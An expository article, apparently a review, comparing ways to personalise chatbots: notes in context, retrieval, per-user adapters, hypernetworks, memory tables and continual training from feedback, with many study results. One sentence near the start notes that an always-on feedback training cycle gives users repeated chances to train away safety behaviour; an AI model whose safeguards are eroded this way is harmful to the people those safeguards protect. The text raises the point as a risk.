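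SDPO is both fine-tuning and a complete feedback cycle. The user state s is the current set of weights, the update rule U is the training step, and the updated model produces the next answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that runs such a cycle in everyday use. A server answers requests and collects the user's corrections, repeated questions and explicit feedback. Separate processes extract the training signals and update the model, so the user doesn't wait for either. A continuing cycle gives a user repeated chances to train away safety behaviour, a risk that Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge.

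### Dynamic evaluation and forgetting

A simpler way to keep training during use is dynamic evaluation, which continues the next-token training of pretraining on whatever text comes in. After each new passage, the system takes a small step that makes the passage more probable:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of log p(new passage | preceding text)

where η sets the size of the step. Researchers used this in the 2010s to improve the predictions of earlier kinds of language model. Gwern wants to revive it for personal assistants, so that corrections outlast the conversation. By Gwern's account, dynamic evaluation helps more the further a user's text is from what the model was trained on, and it can partly make up for a smaller model or a shorter context.

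Next-token training does not distinguish good text from bad, so if the editor's assistant trained on whole conversations, it would learn from its own rejected drafts as well as from the corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy the chatbot answers in a collection of real conversations, many of which had dissatisfied users. Its score on one test of answer quality fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas SDPO on the same collection raised it to 46.1%. Some of the copied answers came from older, weaker models, so the editor's own finished summaries would be much better training material.

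Even good text about a person's interests may not reveal what that person would say. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers who shared their Google search histories, and trained an adapter for each of 150 people on the pages they had visited. The base model was the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Each adapter improved prediction of its owner's unseen pages by 0.380 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The improvement on other participants' pages was 0.107 nats smaller, so over 70% of the gain wasn't specific to the person.

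The adapters then answered a general-knowledge quiz that the participants had also taken. They got more questions right than the base model, but after a correction for the base model's bias toward certain stock phrases, they chose the participant's answer no more often than it did. When a participant had answered wrongly, that person's adapter was less likely than the base model to choose the same wrong answer. The experiment is limited as evidence about feedback, because pages someone has read differ from corrections and a quiz tests knowledge rather than taste. Still, it is a reason not to treat better prediction of a user's text as proof that the assistant fits the user.

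Training on a narrow body of text can also damage abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The weights that store the editor's style are also used for following instructions and writing code, and next-token training on contract summaries does not preserve those skills. Wigbels and colleagues' adapters could no longer answer multiple-choice questions by letter better than chance, although they did well when the researchers scored the text of each option.

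In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) found that adapters, each trained only on the facts about one simulated user, raised a 1.2-billion-parameter model's prediction error on text unrelated to the user from about 0.73 to 2.5 bits per byte on average. That model had no instruction training, and the adapters were trained for 1,500 steps on every fact. On four stronger, instruction-trained models, personal adapters trained with a different recipe improved average performance on questions that required reasoning about the user's facts, though performance fell for at most a fifth of users.

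The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some older or general text into the new training data. If one passage in twenty comes from a general collection, a change that helps with contracts but harms everything else will raise the loss on those passages, and training will counteract it. Gwern considers forgetting largely solved by a little replay and large models, which have more spare capacity. Developers rarely publish their original training data, but Gwern argues that public web text will do. That is plausible for broad skills, but public text won't necessarily preserve the editor's older preferences, because they appear nowhere in it. The replayed material should therefore also include some of the editor's past corrections.

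Replay doesn't help a model use what it has learned. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to produce "B is A", and may overlook a "not" in its training text that it would have noticed in its context. Gwern attributes this to fine-tuning's tendency to memorise each statement in a single form. The proposed cure is to train on paraphrases and on questions and answers that the model writes about the material. For the editor's medical exception, this would mean writing some requests that the exception covers and some that it doesn't, such as a question about a drug's side effects and a request to summarise a drug company's contract.

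### Adapters written by another network

Training a model on each user's feedback can be slow for someone who expects a correction to work at once. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, avoids this delay. Developers train it once on many users' histories. It can then produce an adapter from a new user's history in a single pass, with no training on that user.

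Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DPPM*, address what should happen as the history grows. They split it into consecutive segments and use an existing hypernetwork to turn each one into a list of numbers. Two paths combine these lists. The Evidence path takes a weighted average of all the segments, so an old one can count as much as a recent one. Because it ignores order, it can't tell "short, then long" from "long, then short". The Delta path goes through the segments in order and corrects a running memory:

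new memory = old memory + gate × (new segment − what the memory predicted)

Suppose the memory predicts a preference for brevity of 1.0, the latest segment indicates 0.2, and the gate is 0.5. The new value is then 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 1.0) = 0.6. The real version does this for hundreds of numbers at once and looks up the part of the memory most relevant to the segment. DPPM blends the results of the two paths and turns the blend into an adapter.

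With Qwen3-4B, DPPM answered 54.2% of questions correctly on PersonaMem-v2, a test of using facts and preferences from long histories. The model scored 28.5% with no history, 45.7% with RPMem, an earlier system that only updates in order, and 61.1% when given the relevant facts about the user directly. On PrefEval, DPPM scored 86.8%, RPMem 82.5% and the model without any history 37.7%.

DPPM's advantage over RPMem was largest on questions about people other than the user and on requests to stop using something. The Evidence path also preserved old information. After 32 further segments, the version trained for PersonaMem-v2 kept 97% of its original sensitivity to an early preference, compared with 27% for RPMem. For the PrefEval version, the figures were 67% and 12%. Chen and colleagues trained DPPM separately for each benchmark and used models of only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so how well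 it would handle an editor's working history is unknown.

### Writing facts into a memory table

Li's *User as Engram* avoids an adapter's side effects by storing each fact in its own place. It relies on an unusual type of model, Engram, which has a large table of memory rows alongside its ordinary weights. As the model reads, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into the addresses of certain rows, and the model adds their contents to its activations. To store a fact, the system changes only the rows that belong to a trigger phrase, about 16 per fact, until the model continues the phrase with the right answer.

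Suppose the editor's assistant has to remember when a contract ends. The system could use "The Harlow contract ends in" as the trigger and write "March" into its rows. The model reads those rows only when the last words match the trigger, so the change has no effect on other text. In Li's tests, this method raised the prediction error on unrelated text by 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with about 1.8 for a personal adapter. A hundred facts need about 88 KB, compared with 14.2 MB for the adapter, which had a higher rank than the one calculated above.

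The table can supply a stored fact but can't draw inferences from it, so Li adds one adapter, shared by all users and trained to answer questions from given facts. The table and adapter together recalled every stored fact directly. Averaged over three runs, they answered 41% of questions that required some inference, compared with 7% for personal adapters. The shared adapter makes the model somewhat worse on unrelated text, but the developer has to accept that only once for all users.

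Exact matching is also the method's main weakness. The question "When does Harlow run out?" ends in different words from the stored version, so the model would miss the fact unless the system had stored that wording too. Accuracy was only 13% on questions that required the model to chain two stored facts. With 1,000 facts for one user, the model's first choice was right just 35% of the time, because the rows interfere with one another. Li also had to train the models from scratch, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters, because no trained Engram model was publicly available.

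Because of these limits, the method is suited to names, dates and other facts with predictable wording. A dislike of bullet points has no trigger phrase, because it should apply whatever the editor asks. To build such a preference into the weights, a developer has to change how the model responds to many kinds of request, and so must choose training data that limits the side effects.

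## Choosing between notes and weights: what the comparisons show

A developer can avoid those side effects by storing the editor's preferences as text instead of changing the weights. Developers and users disagree about whether this is the better choice.

### Letta's case for text

Letta, a company that sells memory software for AI agents, argued in December 2025 for teaching an assistant by changing the text in its context, because people can then read what it has learned. If the editor finds the note "All answers: under 150 words", they can see why a medical answer lacked detail. If the same rule were in an adapter, a developer would have to run tests to discover it. The editor can also delete the note, compare it with last month's version or restore an old copy. The note still works when the developer replaces the model, whereas an adapter fits only the model it modifies.

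Letta also doubts that developers can safely retrain a model every time a user corrects it. Ordinary training relies on carefully chosen data and human checks, which developers can't repeat for each correction. Training one shared model on everyone's conversations could leak one user's private details to another. Giving each user a separate adapter avoids the leak, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give a new correction relative to older ones, and notice when training makes the model worse at something else. Letta adds that reinforcement learning usually learns only from a score for each attempt, while a note can use everything the user wrote. This last objection is somewhat weaker now that SDPO trains on the wording of a complaint.

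Letta has a commercial interest in this argument, but it admits that text has limits. It says that the longest contexts of leading models are 200,000 to a million tokens, and that models reason less well as the context fills up. Summarising old material to make room can lose details without warning. Letta's remedy is a background process that tidies the notes between sessions. Letta also expects developers to eventually train some notes into the weights, for example by generating practice conversations from them.

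### Gwern's case for weights

In an essay on personal assistants written in 2025 and 2026, Gwern argues that an hour spent correcting a model with frozen weights is "an hour down the drain", and that users learn that teaching the assistant is pointless and stop trying. Gwern considers written instructions a clumsy fix, since each one takes up context and may have effects the user didn't intend.

Even a context of several million tokens can't hold every email, document and book from a working life. Retrieval helps only when the system searches for the right thing. If the editor once mentioned, while correcting a contract summary, that a client hates exclamation marks, the chatbot's search might not find the remark when it drafts a new letter to that client.

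Gwern's deeper objection is that a prompt mostly selects behaviour the model has already learned and can teach it little that is new. Gwern reports that 100,000 tokens of Gwern's own writing in the context don't make a chatbot write like Gwern. If this is right, it matters much more for some preferences than others. Every current chatbot can write 150 words of plain prose in British English, so the editor's note only has to select that behaviour, but a model may not have learned an unusual personal voice.

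### What each side can reply

Letta can easily answer the complaint that corrections get lost, because a correction is lost only if the system fails to write it down. Letta and Gwern both cite research that likens reading a context to a small training run, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether a model can learn from context.

To make personalisation portable, Gwern suggests keeping an ordered log of every request, correction and document, so that a developer can retrain from it whenever a better model appears. The developer could also delete information by removing its entry and retraining from weights that had never learned it, but that takes far longer than deleting a line from a notes file. To limit forgetting, Gwern suggests replay, which means training on old examples again alongside new ones. Gwern also concedes that fine-tuning on text works less well than putting the same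 text in the context, and that training combined with retrieval works better than training alone, although needing retrieval partly defeats the purpose of training.

The two positions overlap, since Letta would eventually train on its notes and Gwern would keep a written record to train from. They disagree about whether the assistant should rely mainly on text or on weights when it answers, which experiments can test.

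### The 2024 comparison

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, ran the first systematic comparison. They used seven datasets from LaMP, a benchmark that includes predicting a person's product ratings and writing email subjects in that person's style. For retrieval, they put four of the user's past documents into the context, and for fine-tuning, they trained a separate adapter on each user's documents. The base model was FlanT5-XXL (11 billion parameters).

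The best retrieval method improved performance by 14.92% on average over no personalisation. Adapters improved it by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. For email subject lines, the overlap with the user's own wording rose from 0.335 to 0.433 with retrieval and to 0.343 with the best adapter. The emails came from a private collection that the model was unlikely to have seen in training, which may be why adapters helped more there than on the other tasks.

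Adapters were more likely to help users with more documents, while retrieval became less likely to help as the collection grew, probably because there was more irrelevant material to search through. This suggests starting users with text and considering an adapter as their documents accumulate. But FlanT5-XXL is now an old model, and the documents were finished texts and ratings rather than corrections to a chatbot's answers, so the result is best read as a comparison of ordinary adapter training with retrieval in 2024.

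### Style and missing facts

An average over many tasks can hide that a method does well on some and badly on others. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, June 2026) tested style and factual memory separately, again comparing a personal adapter with retrieval, mainly on Qwen3-4B.

Deng tested style on 50 real authors from a public collection of short fiction, each with at least 50 stories. The test hid the last 100 characters of five unseen stories per author and measured the probability each system assigned to the true ending. Retrieval raised the average log-probability by 0.060 nats per token over the model with no history. Putting the author's full history in the context raised it by 0.076, and using an adapter raised it by 0.473. The adapter therefore made a typical token of the true ending about 60% more probable, compared with 6% for retrieval. It beat retrieval for all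 50 authors.

Deng also had AI judges compare endings written by the two systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's ending in 59.8% of 750 judgements. A second Anthropic model favoured the adapter more strongly, but an Amazon model slightly favoured retrieval. The adapter's lead was clearest when the judge compared words and phrases, and weakest when it compared themes. In a blind test of 30 cases, Deng preferred the adapter in 23 of the 29 that were decisive, while Sonnet split the 30 evenly. The adapters probably captured some of the authors' wording, but the visible effect was modest.

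The factual test used 50 invented people. For each one, the system answered six questions about details in the person's history and six about plausible details that weren't in it. The table shows both sets of figures Deng gives for the adapters' recall of details that were present.

| System | Correct when the fact was present | Correct when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
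| Retrieval, with an instruction to say when nothing relevant turned up | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 56.3% or 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with a matching instruction | 42.0% or 70.7% | 53.3% |

The adapter nearly always made up an answer when asked about something the person had never mentioned. A matching instruction closed about half of the 90-point gap, so the fairer difference between the two kinds of storage is 45.7 points. Retrieval has an advantage here because the model can check whether the retrieved passages contain the fact, while an adapter gives it nothing to check. But the retrieval system also failed on nearly two-thirds of the facts that were present, so some of its 99.0% may reflect a general tendency to say no.

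Deng then looked for the part of the adapter responsible. Switching off the adapter's changes to one group of matrices in the later layers made the model 33 points better at recognising absent facts but 20 points worse at recalling present ones. The same changes had therefore improved recall and made the model more likely to invent facts.

The adapter's style advantage over retrieval nearly disappeared on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, falling from 0.413 nats per token to 0.003. Its disadvantage on absent facts grew to 79 points with matching instructions. Deng suspects that heavier preference training makes a model's style harder to shift, but the two models also differ in size and original training data.

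The adapters also did badly on real product reviews from LaMP. They predicted the user's star rating correctly 31.5% of the time, while always guessing five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time. A fifth of their outputs were not a single digit, and some carried on writing a review. When Deng allowed the model to output only the digits 1 to 5, the reported accuracy rose to 100%, and Deng concludes that the adapters had merely stopped following the instruction. That is hard to believe as a full explanation, because only 34.2% of the original outputs with a usable digit were right, and nobody could predict strangers' ratings perfectly. A simpler problem is that each adapter was trained on about five reviews, repeated 20 times. The average user in the 2024 comparison had 185, and adapters slightly improved the predictions there.

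### Training the adapter differently

Deng used ordinary fine-tuning. In *Route to Remember*, an Amazon study published in November, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked how much a better training method could improve an adapter. Their method works much like SDPO, but uses stored memories instead of the user's complaint. The adapted model answers a question without notes, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the original model with the user's recent memories in its context.

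The test used Qwen3.5-9B and eight simulated users from HaluMem, a benchmark in which each user has over 100 sessions of conversation.

| Where the model got its information | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% |
| Notes found by retrieval | 47.8% |
| Past conversations in the context, cut to fit | 51.3% |
| All notes in the context, cut to fit | 51.9% |
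| Adapter, new training method | 59.9% |
| New adapter, checked against the notes | 66.1% |

The two adapters learned from the same questions and answers, so the 23-point difference between them comes from the training method. Many of the poor results for personal adapters, including Deng's, may therefore be due more to ordinary fine-tuning than to storing information in weights. The training data mattered too. Fang and colleagues included questions about facts the user had never given, with a refusal as the right answer. Without those examples, accuracy on such questions fell from 88% to 1%. Deng's training data had no such examples.

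However, when Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the new adapter's accuracy had dropped from 59.9% to 32.4%, while retrieval's had dropped only from 47.8% to 40.1%. Retrieval overtook the adapter after roughly 20 sessions, or about a month of work for an editor with one session a day. The adapter's lead over the text methods also shrank as models grew, from 9.4 points with 4 billion parameters to 1.2 with 27 billion. Larger models seem to make better use of their context, so the lead might disappear in the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

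The best system combined the adapter with the stored notes. The adapter answered first, and a checker compared its answer with the notes. The system kept the answer if the notes supported it, which happened 38% of the time. Otherwise, the original model answered again from the notes. This brought accuracy on absent facts to 99.4%, but lowered accuracy on questions that contradicted the stored facts from 76.0% to 66.1%. Fang and colleagues had first tried to predict from the question alone whether to trust the adapter or the notes, but gained almost nothing.

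No system did well on questions about facts that had changed. The combined system answered 35.1% of them correctly, the adapter alone 29.8% and retrieval 26.6%. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that learns from repeated feedback, because the editor's corrections often replace something it has already stored.

### Texts from real people

HaluMem's users are invented and its questions mostly concern facts. Two studies from September 2026 used text from real people.

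In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) at Google compared three ways of using a person's past writing to personalise models small enough for a phone: as examples in the context, as training data for a personal adapter, and as input to a hypernetwork that outputs an adapter. The models wrote Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and research paper titles on people's behalf, and these could be compared with what those people had actually written.

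Adapters from the hypernetwork produced the most or nearly the most overlap with the person's own words in every set-up. For reviews and posts, they usually improved the result for more than three-quarters of users. Putting examples in the context produced the least overlap, even though it was the best method for predicting the users' actual text. This mismatch is a further reason for caution about Deng's style result, which rests mainly on prediction. Augenstein and colleagues also warn that a hypernetwork will work badly for unusual users, because it builds on what it learned from others. They expect that only training on the person's own data would help such users much.

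The study of individual text corpora by Wigbels and colleagues tested retrieval as well as the adapters trained on people's search histories. For each quiz question, the system added to the context the five most relevant passages from pages the participant had visited. Retrieval barely helped, with or without the adapter. After the correction for stock phrases, the base model chose the participant's answer 33.7% of the time and the adapter 32.9%, averaged over the conditions with and without retrieval, compared with 25% expected by chance.

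Neither notes nor weights made this model answer like the person. The model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, compared with about two-thirds for participants, so it may have been too weak to show a difference. Wigbels and colleagues also point out that people forget much of what they read. A record of pages visited therefore includes information the person did not remember, and the adapter learned some of it.

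### Retrieved notes and notes the model always reads

Most of these comparisons use retrieval as the example of text-based personalisation, which is unfair to notes about how to answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether an assistant could identify a user's interaction preferences, such as how readily it should contact the user unprompted. The memory systems Mem0 and MemOS each scored 50.0% and simple retrieval scored 49.9%, no better than an assistant with no memory. Only memory kept in files gave a clear improvement.

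The retrieval systems found what the user had done in earlier sessions, with whom and when, but rarely found the preferences the user had stated there. The editor would have the same trouble, because a search prompted by a new supply contract will find old supply contracts but may never find "no bullets", which has nothing to do with supply. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports a related problem, that retrieved items can be close in meaning to the request and still miss the timing, the exact details or the user's voice.

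Fang and colleagues' adapter scored 12 points higher than their retrieval system, which they modelled on MemOS. Because that comparison was with retrieval, it shows little about whether an adapter would follow the editor's rules better than a short note that the model reads every time. A closer test compared SDPO with a small model that had the user's preferences in its prompt, and SDPO matched it.

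### Costs of serving and changing models

Li sorts these methods by how much context they use and how much they affect the rest of the model. Text takes up context on every request but leaves the rest of the model unchanged, while an adapter takes up no context but affects everything the model writes. The methods differ in a similar way in the money and time they require.

| Method | Work when the user gives feedback | Extra work for each answer | When the developer changes the model |
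|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | Rewrite a few lines | Read the note | Keep the note |
| Retrieval | Store an entry | Search, then read the results | Keep the entries |
| Whole history in the context | None | Read everything that fits | Keep the history |
| Trained adapter | Run more training | Load the adapter | Train again from saved data |
| Adapter from a hypernetwork | Run the hypernetwork once | Load the adapter | Train a new hypernetwork |

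Fang and colleagues estimate how many questions an adapter must answer before its savings offset the preparation of its training data. Compared with putting the whole history in the context, an adapter saves about 240,000 tokens of reading per question and reaches that point after about 600 questions. Compared with retrieval, it saves only about 310 tokens per question and needs on the order of 100,000 questions. An editor who makes 50 requests a day would reach 600 in 12 working days and 100,000 in about eight years, long after the developer had replaced the model. These estimates leave out the training run itself. Fang and colleagues conclude that weights make most sense for knowledge that thousands of users share. A publisher's house style would therefore be a better candidate than one editor's habits.

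Salemi and Zamani point out that adapters also make it harder to serve many people at once, because the system has to keep loading different ones. Retrieval adds its own delay while the system searches.

Gwern's plan costs more because the model would keep training as it works. Each training step takes roughly three times the computation of ordinary use, and Gwern suggests that designers aim for a system costing over $1,000 a month. Gwern argues that an assistant that multiplies a professional's output is worth this price, and that prices will fall. The expense may be worthwhile for work whose whole value is a personal voice or judgement, but continual training would be a poor way to teach an assistant a simple formatting preference, such as avoiding bullet points.

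### Where to keep a preference

According to *MAPLE* (2026), most commercial systems already combine several forms of memory, so a developer can choose between notes and weights separately for each kind of preference. The table below draws on all these results and on the earlier ones for preference models, but no single experiment has tested the whole table.

| Kind of preference | Data needed | Access to weights | Need to delete it | Where to keep it |
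|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for every answer, such as spelling or layout | One clear correction | None | Any | A short note the model always reads |
| A rule with a condition, such as detail on medical questions | A few corrections | None | Any | A note that states the condition |
| A fact or past decision | One mention | None | Often high | A dated entry, found by retrieval |
| A quality the user recognises but can't describe | About 10 to 50 choices between answers | None, if the developer can score several answers | Any, since the developer can discard the user's scores | A preference model |
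| A personal voice, on a commercial chatbot | Several finished texts | None | Any | Examples in the context |
| A personal voice, on a model the developer controls | Around 50 finished texts or more | Full | Low | An adapter, with the texts saved for retraining |
| A long history the assistant consults constantly | Many sessions | Full | Low | An adapter for recent material, checked against notes |

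Everything the editor corrected in the first week belongs in the first two rows. An adapter would be worth trying if the editor had a large collection of finished letters, worked for a company that ran its own model, and still found that the drafts sounded like someone else. Even then, the company should first put some of those letters in the context and have the editor compare the results without knowing which system wrote each draft.

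## Whether calibration by feedback is separate from fine-tuning and prompting

Some users say that repeated feedback has changed their chatbot in a lasting way that is neither fine-tuning nor ordinary prompting. If they are right, a chatbot can be personalised without changing its weights or giving it notes to read.

### What users report

One version of the claim is Iterative Alignment Theory, which dates from 2025. Aligning a model means making it behave as people intend. In *Introducing Iterative Alignment Theory (IAT)*, Fitzgerald objects that developers do this once, through RLHF and fixed safety rules, and argues that a model should keep adapting to each user through feedback and growing trust. Fitzgerald's *The Meaning of AI Alignment* gives the example of a user who asks about productivity methods. The assistant asks how the user thinks and what they have tried, makes a suggestion,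 and adjusts its advice over several rounds as the user reports what worked.

Fitzgerald's method is prompt-based personalisation with a feedback cycle, because every step changes the text the model reads. The user pastes Fitzgerald's article into a chat, asks the assistant to save the article's principles in memory, adds a profile of how the user thinks, and then edits the memory by hand. If the assistant drifts, Fitzgerald suggests resetting the memory and starting again. Fitzgerald calls the theory proven and field-tested, but does not compare the resulting assistant with one that received the same final text all at once. Fitzgerald also concedes that "deeper alignment was only achievable through direct human moderation intervention", but does not explain what the intervention changed.

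A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT Developed a Persistent Behavioral Architecture*, makes the stronger claim that one user's repeated corrections changed ChatGPT's behaviour without "weight updates". Most of the post is a document in which ChatGPT describes how the user's persistence turned it into something called Ell. In one exchange, the chatbot notes that the user hasn't asked a question, says the two of them have lost the thread, and offers to go back. The document includes a challenge to reproduce such behaviour with prompts or training.

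The behaviour may well have been real, but it has simpler explanations. A long conversation fills the context with the user's corrections and the chatbot's earlier replies, and a language model tends to continue such a pattern. ChatGPT's memory could have carried some of that context into later chats. The user supplied the rest, since the document describes someone who kept "restoring" the model each time it forgot. In that case, part of the user state was simply what the user remembered and typed in again when necessary. The chatbot's own account adds little evidence, because a chatbot has no record of whether anyone has changed its weights.

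Aligning an assistant during use doesn't depend on a new mechanism. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, distinguish it from aligning the model through training and treat it as a problem of interface design. The user and the assistant have to agree on what to produce and how to produce it, and the user has to be able to check the result. For example, before writing a to-do app, a coding assistant could state its planned features and programming language so that the user can correct them.

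### Where the state is and how the system learns it

"Prompting" and "fine-tuning" mainly describe where a system keeps the user state, while "calibration", in the sense of a repeated cycle, describes how the system learns it. The table treats these as separate questions and includes another place to keep the state, a soft prompt. A soft prompt consists of trained vectors that enter the model alongside the vectors for words but don't correspond to any words themselves. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) gives each user a set of these vectors and picks the ones relevant to each question.

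| Where the state is | Learned once | Learned through repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The editor pastes in a style guide | The editor corrects one draft after another in the same chat |
| User notes | The editor fills in a settings box on the first day | CIPHER adds a note after each round |
| A soft prompt | A developer trains it on the editor's past chats | A developer retrains it every week |
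| A preference model | FaST fits 20 weights to one questionnaire | PReF refits its weights after every choice |
| A steering vector | UPSHIFT averages a set of past sessions | The system recomputes the average after every session |
| The weights | A developer trains an adapter on a year of edits | SDPO trains on the user's replies as they arrive |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so calibration isn't an alternative to notes or weights. A system can calibrate with either.

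A soft prompt doesn't fit neatly under either "prompting" or "fine-tuning". It enters through the context like an ordinary prompt, but people can't read it and a developer has to train it. "Fine-tuning" also usually means both storing information in the weights and doing so through many small training steps. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that these steps are too slow for interactive use, while methods that leave the weights alone have to supply the information again for every request. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) avoids both problems with a network that reads a document and outputs an adapter at once, much as the hypernetwork in DPPM does with a user's history. Both networks put the information in the weights without any training on that document or user.

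How a system learns can matter even when the form of storage stays the same. *ProTTT* (2026) trains a small set of parameters on each user's history, and finds that this works well only when written profiles of users guide the training. Similarly, CIPHER's separate notes worked much better on summaries than a single general preference, although both were stored as text.

Calibration is about how a system changes over time, so it can't be identified from the system's state at any one moment. Suppose two editors have identical notes, but one typed hers into a settings box and the other's assistant built his from four corrections. Given the same model and the same request, both assistants draw their answers from the same distribution, so nobody could tell from an answer which note came from feedback. After the next correction, however, the second assistant rewrites its note, while the first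 keeps repeating the mistake until its editor changes the settings.

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that every working system is just some kind of storage. The probability of each possible answer depends on the weights, the context, and any program that steers the activations or picks among the answers. If these are the same for two users, so are the probabilities, however long either user has spent with the chatbot. A lasting change must therefore come from the weights, the context or the program, or from the user, who may have learned to write better requests.

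This objection defeats the strongest claims about Ell, because it rules out a change that exists only in the relationship. But it doesn't make calibration redundant. The update rule determines whether Wednesday's complaint about the medical answer will add an exception, overwrite the length limit or disappear at the end of the chat, and we can't work out that rule just from knowing that the editor's assistant keeps a text file.

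### How context can act like a change to the weights

A more technical argument denies that prompting and fine-tuning are separate in the first place, on the grounds that reading a context is itself a kind of training. The simplest case comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They gave small models pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the context and had them predict y for a new x. The usual way to learn such a relationship is gradient descent, which changes a weight w step by step to reduce the error. Starting from w = 0, one step gives

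w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where N is the number of pairs and η sets the size of the step. With a single pair, x = 1 and y = 2, and η = 0.5, the new weight is 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. Attention, the part of a model that gathers information from earlier tokens, can produce the same prediction without changing any weight. It multiplies the new x by the x in the context, and uses the result to decide how much of the y to add: 0.5 × 2 × (1 × 3) = 3.

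The proof covers a simplified kind of attention, and small models trained on such problems learned to work in this way. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) looked for the same equivalence in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They found that examples in the context changed the model's output probabilities differently from gradient descent, and concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

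A later result is more general because it doesn't assume that the model imitates gradient descent. In each layer, attention produces a vector for the current token, and the layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W. Call the vector a when the editor's note is absent, and a + Δa when it is present. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the layer would give the same output without the note if W changed by

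ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives WΔa, which is exactly what the note contributed. (The full version, for a whole model, also changes some other weights.)

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, a = (1, 0) and Δa = (0, 0.5). ΔW is then a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). Without the note, the changed layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), the same output as the original layer gives with the note. But if another token produces a = (0, 1), the changed layer still outputs (0, 1). The note itself might well affect that token too, in which case it would correspond to a different ΔW.

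Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs of current models and tested it on Gemma 3, a small Google model. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With suitably changed weights and no prompt, the model wrote almost exactly the same forecast. However, the researchers had to recompute the weights for every token, each time by first running the original model with the full prompt.

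The result doesn't turn the editor's note into lasting fine-tuning, because in ordinary use the computer never calculates ΔW, and W stays the same. When the editor opens a new chat without the note, Δa is zero, so the formula makes ΔW zero as well.

A developer could try to save one fixed change to the weights that works for every token, but it would usually be an approximation. Suppose the note adds (0, 0.5) to both the vector (1, 0) and the vector (2, 0). A fixed matrix that adds 0.5 in the first case must add 1 in the second, because doubling the input doubles the effect. The best least-squares compromise adds 0.3 and 0.6. Dherin and colleagues fitted fixed changes in this way for a one-layer model, and the approximation improved on new inputs as they fitted it to more examples. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops the same idea because changes that differ for every token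 are "impractical for durable storage". Once a developer saves and applies a fixed change, the weights are different and the effect remains after the text is gone.

### Learning the same facts from context and from training

If reading a fact in its context and being trained on it were interchangeable in practice, a model should be able to do the same things with the fact either way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context or through fine-tuning.

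One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model saw each name before its description, then had to pick the name that matched a given description. With the data in its context, it was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers during training. Putting the data in context also worked better than fine-tuning for simple logic, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

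The gap was smaller in other cases. When the facts belonged to a large, consistent body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone allowed some reversals, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. When the model was told only which larger group a new category belonged to, context barely helped either. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model write out inferences from the training data, then trained it on those as well. This closed most of the gap, and fine-tuning sometimes did better than context. They used only one model, which is now old, and many of the tests used nonsense words, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

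For the editor, this affects facts more than style. A model whose adapter has learned only that "Harlow dislikes exclamation marks" might avoid them in a letter to Harlow but fail to name Harlow when the editor asks which client dislikes them. The model should manage both if the same sentence is in its context.

Fine-tuning can also work better than putting examples in the prompt. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons disagreed partly because they tested the two methods under unequal conditions, such as fine-tuning for only a single pass. They taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which a grammar determines the permitted strings of symbols. To pass the test, a model had to assign higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with small errors. Fine-tuning generally did better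 on strings from the language the model had learned, and the two methods did equally well on different languages. The two methods produced similar rankings of strings when the models had only partly learned a language, but the rankings diverged as the models became more proficient.

The two studies are compatible because Lampinen and colleagues tested reasoning with individual facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested a pattern spread over up to 1,024 examples. Neither used one person's feedback, but together they suggest that moving the editor's preferences from notes into the model's weights would change how the assistant applies them, even if no information were lost.

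### Turning context into weights

Context distillation deliberately moves what a model does with a text in its context into its weights. A developer trains the model to answer without the text as it would have answered with it. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) compares this to typing a friend's phone number until you no longer need to look it up. The model can also learn from more examples this way than fit in its context at once.

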